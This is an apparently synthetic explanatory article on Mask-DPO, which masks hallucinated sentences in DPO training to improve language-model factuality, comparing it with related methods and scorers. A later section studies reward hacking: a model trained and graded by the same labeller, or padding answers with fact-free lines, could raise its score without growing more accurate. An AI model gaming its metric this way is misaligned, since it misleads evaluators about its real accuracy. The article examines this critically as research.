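# Mask-DPO: training language models for factual accuracy with sentence-level masks

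## Why whole-answer preferences give a mixed signal about facts

Mask-DPO is a method for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make fewer factual errors. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Further training an existing model to make its answers more accurate is called factuality alignment. Usually, the model writes several answers to a question, a scorer judges which is more accurate, and training shifts the model towards that answer and away from a worse one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, object that the better answer usually still contains false sentences and the worse one true sentences, so comparing whole answers also trains the model towards some false sentences and away from some true ones. Their method leaves those sentences out of the training signal.

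### True and false sentences in one answer

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that the reference source contradicts or does not support. A true statement therefore counts as a hallucination if the source omits it.

*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model answers with a label on every sentence, gives an example in which a model answers a question about the Persian scholar Omar Khayyam's contributions to mathematics in four sentences. The first describes him as a mathematician and poet best known for algebra and geometry, which the reference document supports. The second credits him with a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle", but the document lists a work on dividing the quadrant of a circle. The third credits him with work in number theory and a part in developing the decimal system, but the document doesn't support the claim about the decimal system.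 The fourth, a hope that the answer was helpful, makes no factual claim.

Answers often mix accurate and inaccurate sentences. In English answers that an early 7-billion-parameter model, InternLM, wrote without a reference document, Ji and colleagues found 41% of sentences supported, 24% contradicted and 33% unverifiable. Errors also tend to occur in the same answers. An English sentence was hallucinated 58.5% of the time when an earlier sentence in the answer was, and 14.6% of the time otherwise. About four in ten sentences that followed an error were therefore not hallucinated.

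A single sentence can also mix true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found both supported and unsupported information in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. The decimal-system sentence is an example, since the annotators' correction deletes the decimal system and keeps the theory of numbers. A method that sorts sentences into true and false therefore reduces the mixing but doesn't eliminate it.

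### What DPO does with a pair of answers

The comparisons take the form of preference pairs: two answers to one question, one marked preferred and the other rejected. The standard way to train on them used to have two stages. Engineers fitted a separate reward model that predicted which answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r(x,y)$ on an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the model that best balances reward against drift has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives

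$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that this best model assigns to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (a frozen copy of the starting model), and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how heavily drift counts. $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

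$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains $|\mathcal{D}|$ preference pairs, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer's log-ratio, $\Delta(y)$, is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. Both log-ratios start at zero, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's log-ratio increases relative to the rejected one's.

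A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the prompt and the sentences before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. For a preferred answer with sentences $s_1,\dots,s_N$, Gu and colleagues expand the log-ratio sentence by sentence, which comes to

$$\Delta(y_w)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})\big],$$

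where $s_{<i}$ stands for the sentences before $s_i$. The rejected answer expands in the same way, with a minus sign in front. Nothing in the sum depends on whether a sentence is true.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters, pushes $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ up and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ down. Both pushes are multiplied by one weight for the pair, which is larger the more wrongly the model currently orders the two answers. Training therefore pushes up every sentence in the preferred answer with the same weight. If the Khayyam answer wins its comparison, training pushes up the wrong book title along with the accurate opening, and if it loses, training pushes both down.

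However, DPO's upward push on a preferred answer does not guarantee that the answer becomes more probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which can widen while both answers become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). When they trained Llama-3-8B on single prompts to prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, on average over ten runs, while variants of the same word became more probable. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could even sharply raise the probability of "Yes". *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected answers both became less probable on test data too. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs of answers that have similar internal representations in the model, which may well include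 two answers by one model to the same factual question. The claim that DPO raises the probability of false sentences in preferred answers is therefore safest as a claim about the direction of the training signal, and how often the trained model writes those sentences has to be measured.

### Why ranking whole answers can still work

Whole-answer training came before Mask-DPO and produced results. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) started from evidence that models contain usable signs of their own uncertainty, and asked whether training could use them. They argued that ordinary next-word training can reward a model for spreading probability over many possible answers, including wrong ones. Preferences let the trainer penalise falsehood directly, and automatic scoring avoids the need for human fact-checkers, who took about nine minutes to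 check one biography.

FactTune samples several answers to each prompt and gives each a truthfulness score. One version extracts the individual claims and uses the share that Wikipedia supports as the score. The other needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers to it from a model, and uses the share that falls into the largest group of matching answers as the model's confidence. FactTune then pairs every answer to a prompt with every other, drops ties, marks the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trains with DPO. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs.

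On biographies of people outside the training set, the Wikipedia version raised Llama-2-7B's correct claims per answer from 12.19 to 17.06 and cut its incorrect claims from 5.19 to 2.00. The same scorer ranked the training answers and produced these counts, which would be a reason for doubt without human ratings of a similar model. Human raters put the accuracy of Llama-1 biographies at 58% before factuality tuning and 85% after.

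A noisy signal can still favour the truth on balance. Suppose the preferred answer has three true sentences and one false one, and the rejected answer has one true sentence and three false ones. Training pushes every sentence in the preferred answer up and every sentence in the rejected answer down, so six of the eight pushes go the right way and two go the wrong way. Across many pairs, a claim that appears more often in losing answers than in winning ones gets a net push down. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) has a similar theorem for whole answers: a DPO step makes an answer more probable when it wins more often than the current model implies.

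The signal is much noisier when the two answers are almost equally accurate. If each has ten sentences, with six true in the preferred answer and five in the other, training favors four false sentences and penalizes five true ones, so the signal is wrong for nine of the twenty. FactTune keeps such pairs because it discards only exact ties.

Length causes a separate problem because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, while the ranking uses the proportion of claims that are true. Suppose an answer with three sentences, all true, is ranked above one with six true sentences and four false ones. Training then raises the probability of three true sentences and lowers the probability of six, so the model may partly learn to write less. This outcome is not certain, since the number of correct claims rose in FactTune's Llama-2 biographies.

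Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, came to whole-answer pairs by asking why the ordinary training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant makes it less accurate. When the raw Llama-2 70B wrote biographies from a prompt with five examples, 53.1% of its claims were supported. The figure was 44.7% after fine-tuning on human-written answers and 42.3% after DPO for following instructions. The researchers offer two explanations. Human-written answers contain facts the model does not know, and imitating them encourages it to assert unfamiliar things. Rewards for helpfulness also favour long, detailed answers, which leave more room for error.

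FLAME changes both fine-tuning and DPO. The model first classifies which questions call for a factual answer. For those questions, fine-tuning uses the raw model's own answers instead of human ones. In the DPO stage, Lin and colleagues keep the usual instruction-following pairs and add factuality pairs for the fact-based questions, each made from the answers with the highest and lowest share of correct claims. They discard a factuality pair if its two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. FLAME scored 47.9% on biographies and was about as helpful as the ordinary recipe, with a win rate of 51.2%. Using only factuality pairs after ordinary fine-tuning gave 47.1% on biographies but won only 40.8% of the helpfulness comparisons. Helpfulness is a property of the whole answer, so using pairs of whole answers lets the same loss train for both helpfulness and factuality.

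Lin and colleagues also used a classifier to find sentences that needed no fact-check, such as "Of course", and left them out of the factuality score. The biography result dropped from 45.0% to 42.9%, and they suspect that the classifier made too many mistakes. The filter changed the ranking of answers but not the loss, so the experiment does not test masking directly, but it suggests that sentence-level labels help only if the labeller is good enough.

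### How ANAH-v2 and FActScore check facts

Mask-DPO takes its sentence labels from ANAH-v2, a 7-billion-parameter model that also scores some of the method's results. Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) designed the model to judge one sentence at a time, given the question and a reference document. If the sentence contains nothing checkable, the model labels it No Fact. Otherwise, it extracts the relevant passages from the document and compares the sentence with them. It labels the sentence No Hallucination if the passages support it, Contradictory Hallucination if they conflict with it, and Unverifiable Hallucination if there isn't enough evidence to tell. No Fact and No Hallucination both count as hallucination-free, so the Khayyam answer scores two out of four, with one of those points coming from its polite closing line.

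The training data grew in three stages:

| Stage | Topics | Answers | Labelled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data, labelled by GPT-4 and checked by people | 800 | 2,798 | 12,188 |
| Answers from 13 more models | 800 | 46,006 | 209,241 |
| New topics and questions | 3,172 | 196,930 | 822,520 |

No person checked the new labels after the seed stage. The annotator model from each stage labelled the data for the next, labelling every sentence several times and keeping the majority label. Its accuracy on held-out ANAH sentences rose from 84.85% to 88.18% and then 89.55%, compared with 86.97% for GPT-4. The final model reached 88.03% when it labelled each sentence only once.

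Roughly one label in ten is therefore wrong on familiar material. Some of these errors may be harmless for Mask-DPO, since a sentence counts as hallucinated whether it is labeled Contradictory or Unverifiable. Accuracy on outside test sets was 81.54% for HaluEval (English) and 94.44% for HalluQA (Chinese).

FActScore, by Min and colleagues, works below the level of the sentence. A language model splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and a checker decides whether a chosen knowledge source supports each of them. For biographies the source is Wikipedia. If an answer $y$ contains $n$ atomic facts and the source supports $k$ of them, its score is the supported share:

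$$f(y)=\frac{k}{n}.$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool, states that the calculation assumes that whether a fact is supported is beyond debate, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies meet these conditions reasonably well. Human annotators applying the measure gave ChatGPT 58.3%. The best automatic checkers came within about two points of the human scores, though the best checker varied by model and individual verdicts were less reliable than averages.

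The measure covers precision but not recall, which is how much of what matters an answer includes. As Min and colleagues define it, FActScore has no penalty for short answers and leaves refusals out of the average, so a model can raise its score by attempting less. By default, however, the released software lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts, according to a copy of its documentation on awesome.ecosyste.ms. Lin and colleagues report their scores without this penalty. One FActScore result may therefore include the penalty while another does not, and a percentage is easier to interpret alongside the number of correct and incorrect facts.

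## How Mask-DPO builds its data and masks the loss

Gu and colleagues use the sentence labels from ANAH-v2 to choose two answers for a preference pair, and then to decide which sentences of those answers are included in the loss.

### From questions to preference pairs

The training set contains 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes 32 answers to each question without seeing a reference document. It samples each token (a word or part of a word) from the 40 most probable ones (top-k sampling). The temperature is 0.8, and a lower temperature would favour the most probable tokens more strongly, making the answers more alike.

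ANAH-v2 then labels every sentence of every answer. Let $a_i=1$ if sentence $i$ is a hallucination and $a_i=0$ if it is not. An answer with $N$ sentences gets the score

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-a_i),$$

which is its share of hallucination-free sentences. The answer with the highest score becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. Gu and colleagues drop a pair if its two answers are the same, if the preferred answer has no correct sentence, or if the rejected answer has no incorrect one. After the last two filters, every pair has at least one sentence to push up and one to push down.

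Even the best of 32 answers usually contains errors. When Gu and colleagues had the untrained model answer each test question 32 times and kept the best answer, ANAH-v2 flagged about 24% of the sentences in the chosen answers. The training questions are of the same kind, so the mask probably removes around a quarter of the sentences in preferred answers.

Mask-DPO counts sentences without any factual claim as correct, which has the side effect of favouring them in training. If a preferred answer ends with a polite closing line, training raises the probability of that line along with the true statements. If a rejected answer ends with the same line, the mask removes it, so training doesn't lower its probability.

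Training uses eight A100 GPUs and makes three passes over the pairs, with a learning rate of 5e-6 and 64 pairs in each batch. Each question yields at most one pair, so training takes at most about 380 updates. Gu and colleagues don't report the value of $\beta$ or how many pairs passed the filters.

### The masked loss

DPO adds up the log-ratios $\delta_i$ of all the sentences in an answer, where $\delta_i$ is the log-ratio of sentence $i$ given the prompt and the sentences before it. Mask-DPO multiplies each $\delta_i$ by 0 or 1 before adding them up.

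With the superscripts $w$ and $l$ for the preferred and rejected answers, the masked sums are

$$M_w=\sum_i \mathbb{1}[a_i^w=0]\,\delta_i^w,\qquad M_l=\sum_j \mathbb{1}[a_j^l=1]\,\delta_j^l,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The loss has the same form as before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[M_w-M_l]\big).$$

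The paper's definition of the rejected sum lists the preferred answer's sentences and labels as its inputs. This is a misprint, since the final loss uses the rejected answer's sentences and labels.

If the preferred answer is entirely true and the rejected one entirely false, the masks remove nothing and the loss is ordinary DPO. Mask-DPO differs most from DPO when the two answers are almost equally accurate. In the earlier example, where two ten-sentence answers had six and five true sentences, DPO pushed nine of the twenty sentences the wrong way. Mask-DPO removes those nine from the loss and trains on the other eleven.

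To show the arithmetic on a smaller pair, suppose that partway through training the five sentences of the preferred answer have log-ratios of 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the third sentence is false. The four sentences of the rejected answer have log-ratios of −0.5, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, and the first sentence is true. Let $\beta$ be 0.1.

| | DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred sum | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.6 | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.0 |
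| Rejected sum | −0.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −1.4 | −0.3 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.9 |
| Margin (preferred minus rejected) | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Loss | 0.554 | 0.603 |
| Weight on the pair, $\sigma(-\beta\times\text{margin})$ | 0.426 | 0.453 |

In DPO, 1.1 of the 3.0 margin comes from making a false statement more probable (0.6) and a true one less probable (0.5). DPO's loss is lower than Mask-DPO's, but that doesn't mean it learned better, because the two losses measure different things.

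The last row matters more as training goes on, because the weight scales every update from the pair and shrinks as the margin grows. If the false sentence had a log-ratio of 20.6 instead of 0.6, DPO's margin would be 23, its loss would fall to 0.096 and its weight to 0.091, so the pair would have little further influence on the true sentences. Under Mask-DPO, all three values would stay the same, so the mask also prevents gains on a false sentence from weakening training on the true ones.

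The same formula would work with labels for clauses or phrases, which could separate the true and false parts of a sentence. Gu and colleagues expect these finer labels to give better results but note a lack of models that can produce them.

### What a masked sentence still affects

A masked sentence contributes no direct gradient, but its probability can still change because all sentences depend on the same model parameters. An update that makes one sentence more probable can also affect others, especially similar ones. The mask also doesn't teach the model that a false sentence in a preferred answer is false. Training teaches the model to avoid that claim only if it also appears in a rejected answer.

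Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, make the point about shared parameters for a mask with a different purpose. They remove about 50 very common token types, such as commas and "the", from the DPO score but leave them in the text the model reads. Their algebra also applies to masks over sentences. Let $k$ be the part of the $\beta$-scaled margin that the mask keeps, and $h$ the part it removes. DPO moves the parameters along $\sigma(-k-h)\nabla(k+h)$, where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient, and the masked loss moves them along $\sigma(-k)\nabla k$. The mask therefore changes both the direction and size of the update.

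A mask can help or hurt, depending on its size. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, the mask of 50 token types raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from DPO's 50.4% to 53.1%. The win rate was below DPO's with about 25 types (48.2%) and with about 100 (42.7%). Gu and colleagues compare their mask with no mask, but not with a random mask of the same size, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the labels and how much from having fewer terms in the loss.

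A masked sentence also stays in the context of the sentences after it. In the worked example, the fourth sentence of the preferred answer is true, but its log-ratio of 0.1 is computed with the false third sentence in its context. Training therefore makes a true sentence more probable after a false one. This might teach the model to recover from its own errors. It might also use part of the training signal on contexts that a more accurate model would rarely produce, and teach the model to associate true statements with false ones before them.

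How much this matters depends on how strongly one error leads to another. In ANAH's English data, the hallucination rate was 58.5% for sentences after an earlier hallucination and 14.6% otherwise. Ji and colleagues found a similar gap in Chinese, 52.5% against 17.2%. These gaps suggest a strong link, but much of their size may come from mixing two kinds of answer. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote one answer with the reference document in view, and InternLM wrote another without it. About 9% of the English sentences were hallucinated in the GPT-3.5 answers and 57% in the InternLM answers. An early error therefore makes it more likely that InternLM wrote the answer, and so that a later sentence is wrong, even if neither error causes the other. With equal numbers of two-sentence answers from each model, and errors independent within each model's answers, the same calculation would give 51% and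 24%.

Removing an error and checking how the rest of the answer changes gives better evidence. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with models that describe images in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*. When they removed mentions of non-existent objects from the second sentence of a description, later sentences mentioned fewer non-existent objects and more real ones.

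Their training method, SENTINEL, builds on this result. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of an image description, and two object detectors check whether the objects in each candidate appear in the image. SENTINEL pairs a clean candidate with a hallucinated one as preference data, using the preceding text as context for both. It then adds the clean sentence to the context and repeats the process, so the context stays free of detected errors. As in Mask-DPO, the loss excludes the context.

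Peng and colleagues object that Mask-DPO masks parts of its data "without fully considering their potential impact on model learning". Their evidence comes from training LLaVA-v1.5-7B with three kinds of context and measuring how many of its image descriptions contained a non-existent object:

| Context during training | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.7% |
| Hallucinated sentences | 14.3% |
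| The model's own most probable sentences | 8.6% |
| Clean sentences | 4.3% |

The context clearly made a difference, since the rate with clean text was half the rate with the model's own text. Hallucinated context still gave about four fifths of the improvement. The gap was smaller on a second benchmark, AMBER, where the rate was 14.6% with clean context, 15.6% with the model's own text and 18.6% with hallucinated text, compared with 35.5% before training.

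Peng and colleagues did not test Mask-DPO, and the two methods use context differently. SENTINEL's two candidates follow identical text, so the context terms would cancel even without a mask, whereas Mask-DPO compares two complete answers, each with its own earlier sentences, both true and false. The objection is therefore plausible but untested for factual questions. A simple test would be to also mask every sentence after the first error in a preferred answer and see whether accuracy rises.

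### Why the model must write its own training answers

Accurate labels are not enough if the answers come from the wrong source. Gu and colleagues trained the same Llama model with Mask-DPO on three sets of answers. They counted ANAH-v2's labels on the answers to 177 test questions:

| Training answers | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Llama) | 461 | 476 | 49.19% |
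| Llama's own | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% |
| Written by InternLM2-7B | 419.2 | 296.8 | 59.43% |
| Llama's own, with a reference document for the preferred answer only | 877 | 1,347 | 39.43% |

FActScore ranks the four models in the same order. Training on another model's answers improved the share correct by about a third as much as training on Llama's own. One likely reason is that the other model's answers contain errors Llama would not make and lack errors it would. Lowering the probability of a sentence that Llama would hardly ever write does little to improve its accuracy.

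The result for the reference document is more surprising, because a document should make the preferred answers more accurate. Gu and colleagues suggest that using different prompts for preferred and rejected answers caused the harm, and point to a similar finding by Lin and colleagues. One clue to how this happened is that the trained model wrote 12.6 sentences per answer, compared with 5.3 before training, with nearly twice as many correct sentences but almost three times as many incorrect ones. Llama could copy details from the document when it wrote the preferred answers, but training then raised the probability of those details given the question alone. The model may have learned to write in as much detail as if it had the document, without learning the facts. Masking does not prevent this, because the sentences it keeps are true.

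Peng and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect. When GPT-4 rewrote their training sentences in another style, the share of descriptions with hallucinations rose from 4.3% to 4.8%.

The sampling temperature also affects the score. Gu and colleagues report 65.30% at 0.25, 67.96% at 0.5, 76.02% at 0.75, 77.53% at the default of 0.8 and 74.24% at 1.0. They left out a temperature of 0 because the answers varied too little to form pairs. Low temperatures probably cause a milder version of this problem, with little difference between the best and worst of 32 answers.

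The models' answers also differed greatly in length, which the percentages don't show. On the test questions, the model trained at temperature 0.75 wrote 952 sentences, the default model (0.8) wrote 709, and the model trained at 1.0 wrote about 973. Such a small change in temperature is unlikely to shorten answers by a quarter and then lengthen them again. Answer length probably varies a good deal between training runs, so the small lead of 0.8 over 0.75 is hard to interpret.

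Starting from an instruction-tuned model seems to matter less. Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1-8B on the preferred answers and then applied Mask-DPO. The resulting model scored 76.67%, even though fine-tuning had trained it to imitate whole answers, including their false sentences.

### What sentence labels cost

Writing 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions produces 257,472 answers. The untrained model wrote about 5.3 sentences per answer on the test questions, so ANAH-v2 has to label roughly 1.4 million sentences, more than the 822,520 labelled sentences in its own data. Human annotation would be too expensive, since it would take some 86,000 hours at Ji and colleagues' estimate of about 20 minutes per answer.

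Most of this labelling serves to choose the pairs. Only two of the 32 answers to each question are used in training, and these contain about 85,000 sentences in total. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs would need the same ranking, so the mask requires almost no extra labelling. It also adds little computation to training, because the data format that Gu and colleagues published with their training code includes a list of each answer's sentences and their labels, so ANAH-v2 does not have to run during training.

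Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, consider sentence labels an unnecessary expense. Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a single label $h$, 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated. They started from about 80,000 existing preference pairs, so they needed at most about 160,000 labels for the original answers. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels from the question and answer, without a reference document.

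F-DPO makes two changes to DPO. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. It then subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the margin of every pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer, so that the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\lambda(h_l-h_w)]\big).$$

Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a pair with a margin of 30 has a weight of only 0.05 in DPO but 0.999 in F-DPO. F-DPO therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart at margins where DPO has nearly stopped. Pairs whose answers are both factual or both hallucinated get the ordinary DPO loss.

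The final set has 45,000 pairs, some of them synthetic. A language model made the synthetic pairs by rewriting each correct answer to include two or three subtle errors. When a sentence is the same in both answers, DPO's upward and downward pushes on its probability largely cancel, so these pairs can isolate the errors without a mask.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the results, on a scale from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that it graded below 5:

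| Model | Untrained | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

F-DPO beat DPO on all seven models and beat the untrained model on all but Gemma-2-2B. On Qwen2.5-14B, DPO's hallucination rate fell from 8.0% to 3.6% with swapping alone, to 3.2% with the subtracted amount alone, and to 0.8% with both. Results on outside questions were mixed. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. On AlpacaEval prompts, the hallucination rate fell for four models and rose slightly for three.

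Chaduvula and colleagues report no run of Mask-DPO in their main experiments or appendices. They compare the two methods only in a table of features, so their results show that one label per answer can improve on DPO, but they don't rule out a further gain from sentence labels. Swapping would also leave Mask-DPO's pairs unchanged, because the more accurate answer already comes first.

The single label would probably work poorly for those pairs. Llama's answers contain about five sentences, and roughly half of its sentences are hallucinated, so even the best of 32 answers will often include an error. A strict judge would then label both answers in many pairs as hallucinated, and F-DPO would treat those pairs just as ordinary DPO does. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label cannot represent partly correct answers.

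## How much accuracy improves, and what the scores count

Gu and colleagues tested Mask-DPO on topics absent from the training set. The in-domain test has 177 questions from ANAH, the collection that also supplied the training questions. The out-of-domain test has 183 biography requests from the set Min and colleagues created for FActScore. Both ANAH-v2 and FActScore graded the ANAH answers, but only FActScore graded the biographies, because ANAH-v2 was not trained on that task.

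| Model | ANAH questions, ANAH-v2 score | ANAH questions, FActScore | Biography, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 49.19% | 19.43% | 30.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with FactTune | 56.83% | 22.67% | 37.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with FLAME | 62.96% | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% | 39.39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 53.44% | 21.92% | 40.47% |

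Mask-DPO raised all three scores. On the ANAH questions, the small trained model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama by 24 points when scored with ANAH-v2 and by 3.6 points with FActScore. On biographies, it came within about a point of the larger model. The paper gives no margins of error, and its Mask-DPO figures are averages over five repetitions, while those for the untrained models come from a single run.

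In these tests, the models always wrote the most probable next token. Gu and colleagues also had them sample from the 40 most probable tokens, which is closer to how chatbots usually run. With sampling, Mask-DPO raised the ANAH-v2 score from 47.79% to 70.67%, a gain of 23 points instead of 28.

### How much of the gain comes from the mask

Mask-DPO differs from FactTune and FLAME in how it chooses its pairs as well as in the mask, so the fairest test of the mask is ordinary DPO on the same data. Gu and colleagues ran this comparison on the ANAH questions. The sentence counts below are totals for the test set, and the claim counts are averages per answer:

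| | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | ANAH-v2 score | True claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 5.95 | 21.29 | 19.43% |
| DPO | 446.6 | 206 | 68.44% | 5.71 | 18.98 | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% | 5.90 | 18.59 | 25.56% |

The mask added 9.1 points by ANAH-v2 and 2.1 by FActScore, about a third of the total gain on each. The sentence counts also fit the argument for masking, which is that ordinary DPO penalises true sentences in rejected answers. Ordinary DPO removed more than half of the incorrect sentences but also lost a few correct ones. With the mask, the model wrote about 100 more correct sentences than with DPO and 45 fewer incorrect ones.

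The mask's effect is much smaller when measured by claim counts. Per answer, it added an average of 0.19 true claims and removed 0.39 false ones. FActScore is an average over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Calculated from the table's averages, the share of true claims across all answers is 21.8% for the untrained model, 23.1% for DPO and 24.1% for Mask-DPO, so the mask adds about one percentage point.

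Gu and colleagues report no plain DPO run on biographies, so it is unclear how much of the gain there comes from the mask. FactTune, which trains on whole answers, improved by 7.7 points on biographies, compared with 9.1 for Mask-DPO. FactTune also used FActScore to rank its training answers, which may have given it an advantage on this test.

Three other variants of DPO scored lower than Mask-DPO on the ANAH questions. Among them, TDPO, which controls drift from the reference model token by token, scored 70.95%. DPOP, which adds a penalty if the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was at the start of training, scored 67.08%, slightly below ordinary DPO. The penalty is meant to prevent likelihood displacement, so preventing displacement is probably not enough to explain the mask's benefit. However, Gu and colleagues used each method's standard settings without tuning them for this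 task.

The third variant, SePO, trains only on tokens that a separate model selects as important. Its printed score is 58.45%, but the counts beside it, 254 correct and 611.4 incorrect sentences, work out to 29%. Swapping the two counts would give 71%, so a swap does not explain the error. The published ICLR version has the same figures. Gu and colleagues conclude that SePO did much worse than DPO, and suggest that its token-scoring model lacked training on this task. The result is unusable until someone corrects the numbers.

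### When the scorer also chose the training data

ANAH-v2 both labelled the training data and graded the test answers, and about one in ten of its labels is wrong. If it regularly labels some kind of false sentence as true, training will favour such sentences and the test will count them as correct. The score could then rise without the answers becoming more accurate, a problem known as reward hacking.

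Gu and colleagues give two replies to the concern that the model merely learned to score well on ANAH-v2. First, its FActScore also rose, although FActScore played no part in building the data. Second, they compared ordinary DPO, trained on pairs chosen with ANAH-v2, to FactTune, trained on pairs chosen with FActScore. If each model had merely learned to score well on the metric used to choose its pairs, FactTune should have scored higher on FActScore. DPO scored higher on both, by 68.44% to 56.83% on ANAH-v2 and by 23.43% to 22.67% on FActScore. The second reply is clever, but the lead on FActScore is less than a percentage point. In discussing limitations, Gu and colleagues call the method's performance "somewhat exaggerated" and accept that the risk of reward hacking "cannot be completely avoided".

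FActScore also shows an improvement, but a much smaller one than ANAH-v2. On the same questions, Mask-DPO cut incorrect sentences by 66% according to ANAH-v2 but false claims by only 13% according to FActScore. Part of this gap may arise because ANAH-v2 scores sentences and FActScore scores individual claims. If one of five claims in a sentence is false, ANAH-v2 counts the whole sentence as incorrect. Correcting that claim removes one incorrect sentence out of one, but perhaps only one false claim out of many in the answer.

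FActScore's results on these questions are also doubtful. It rated only about a fifth of the untrained model's claims as true, while ANAH-v2 accepted about half of its sentences. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, consider FActScore's claim extraction suitable only for biographies. They also found that the choice of evidence can matter more than the training method. When they checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points and the ranking of methods changed.

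Human ratings of a few hundred answers would help show which scorer is more accurate. Tian and colleagues collected such ratings for FactTune, but Gu and colleagues report none for Mask-DPO.

### Sentences that state no facts

Both training and the test count sentences without facts as hallucination-free, so a model can also raise its ANAH-v2 score by adding such sentences. For example, if an answer has two true sentences and two false ones, adding an introductory line and a friendly closing line would raise its score from 50% to 67%.

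The example Gu and colleagues use to illustrate their method contains several such lines. The question is "What is a hei-tiki?", and the reference document describes a Māori neck pendant, usually carved from greenstone, that women wore as a fertility symbol. The trained model's answer includes a line introducing "some key facts", a heading that repeats the question, and a closing hope that the explanation helps. It also mentions the pendant's cultural importance or heritage four times in slightly different words.

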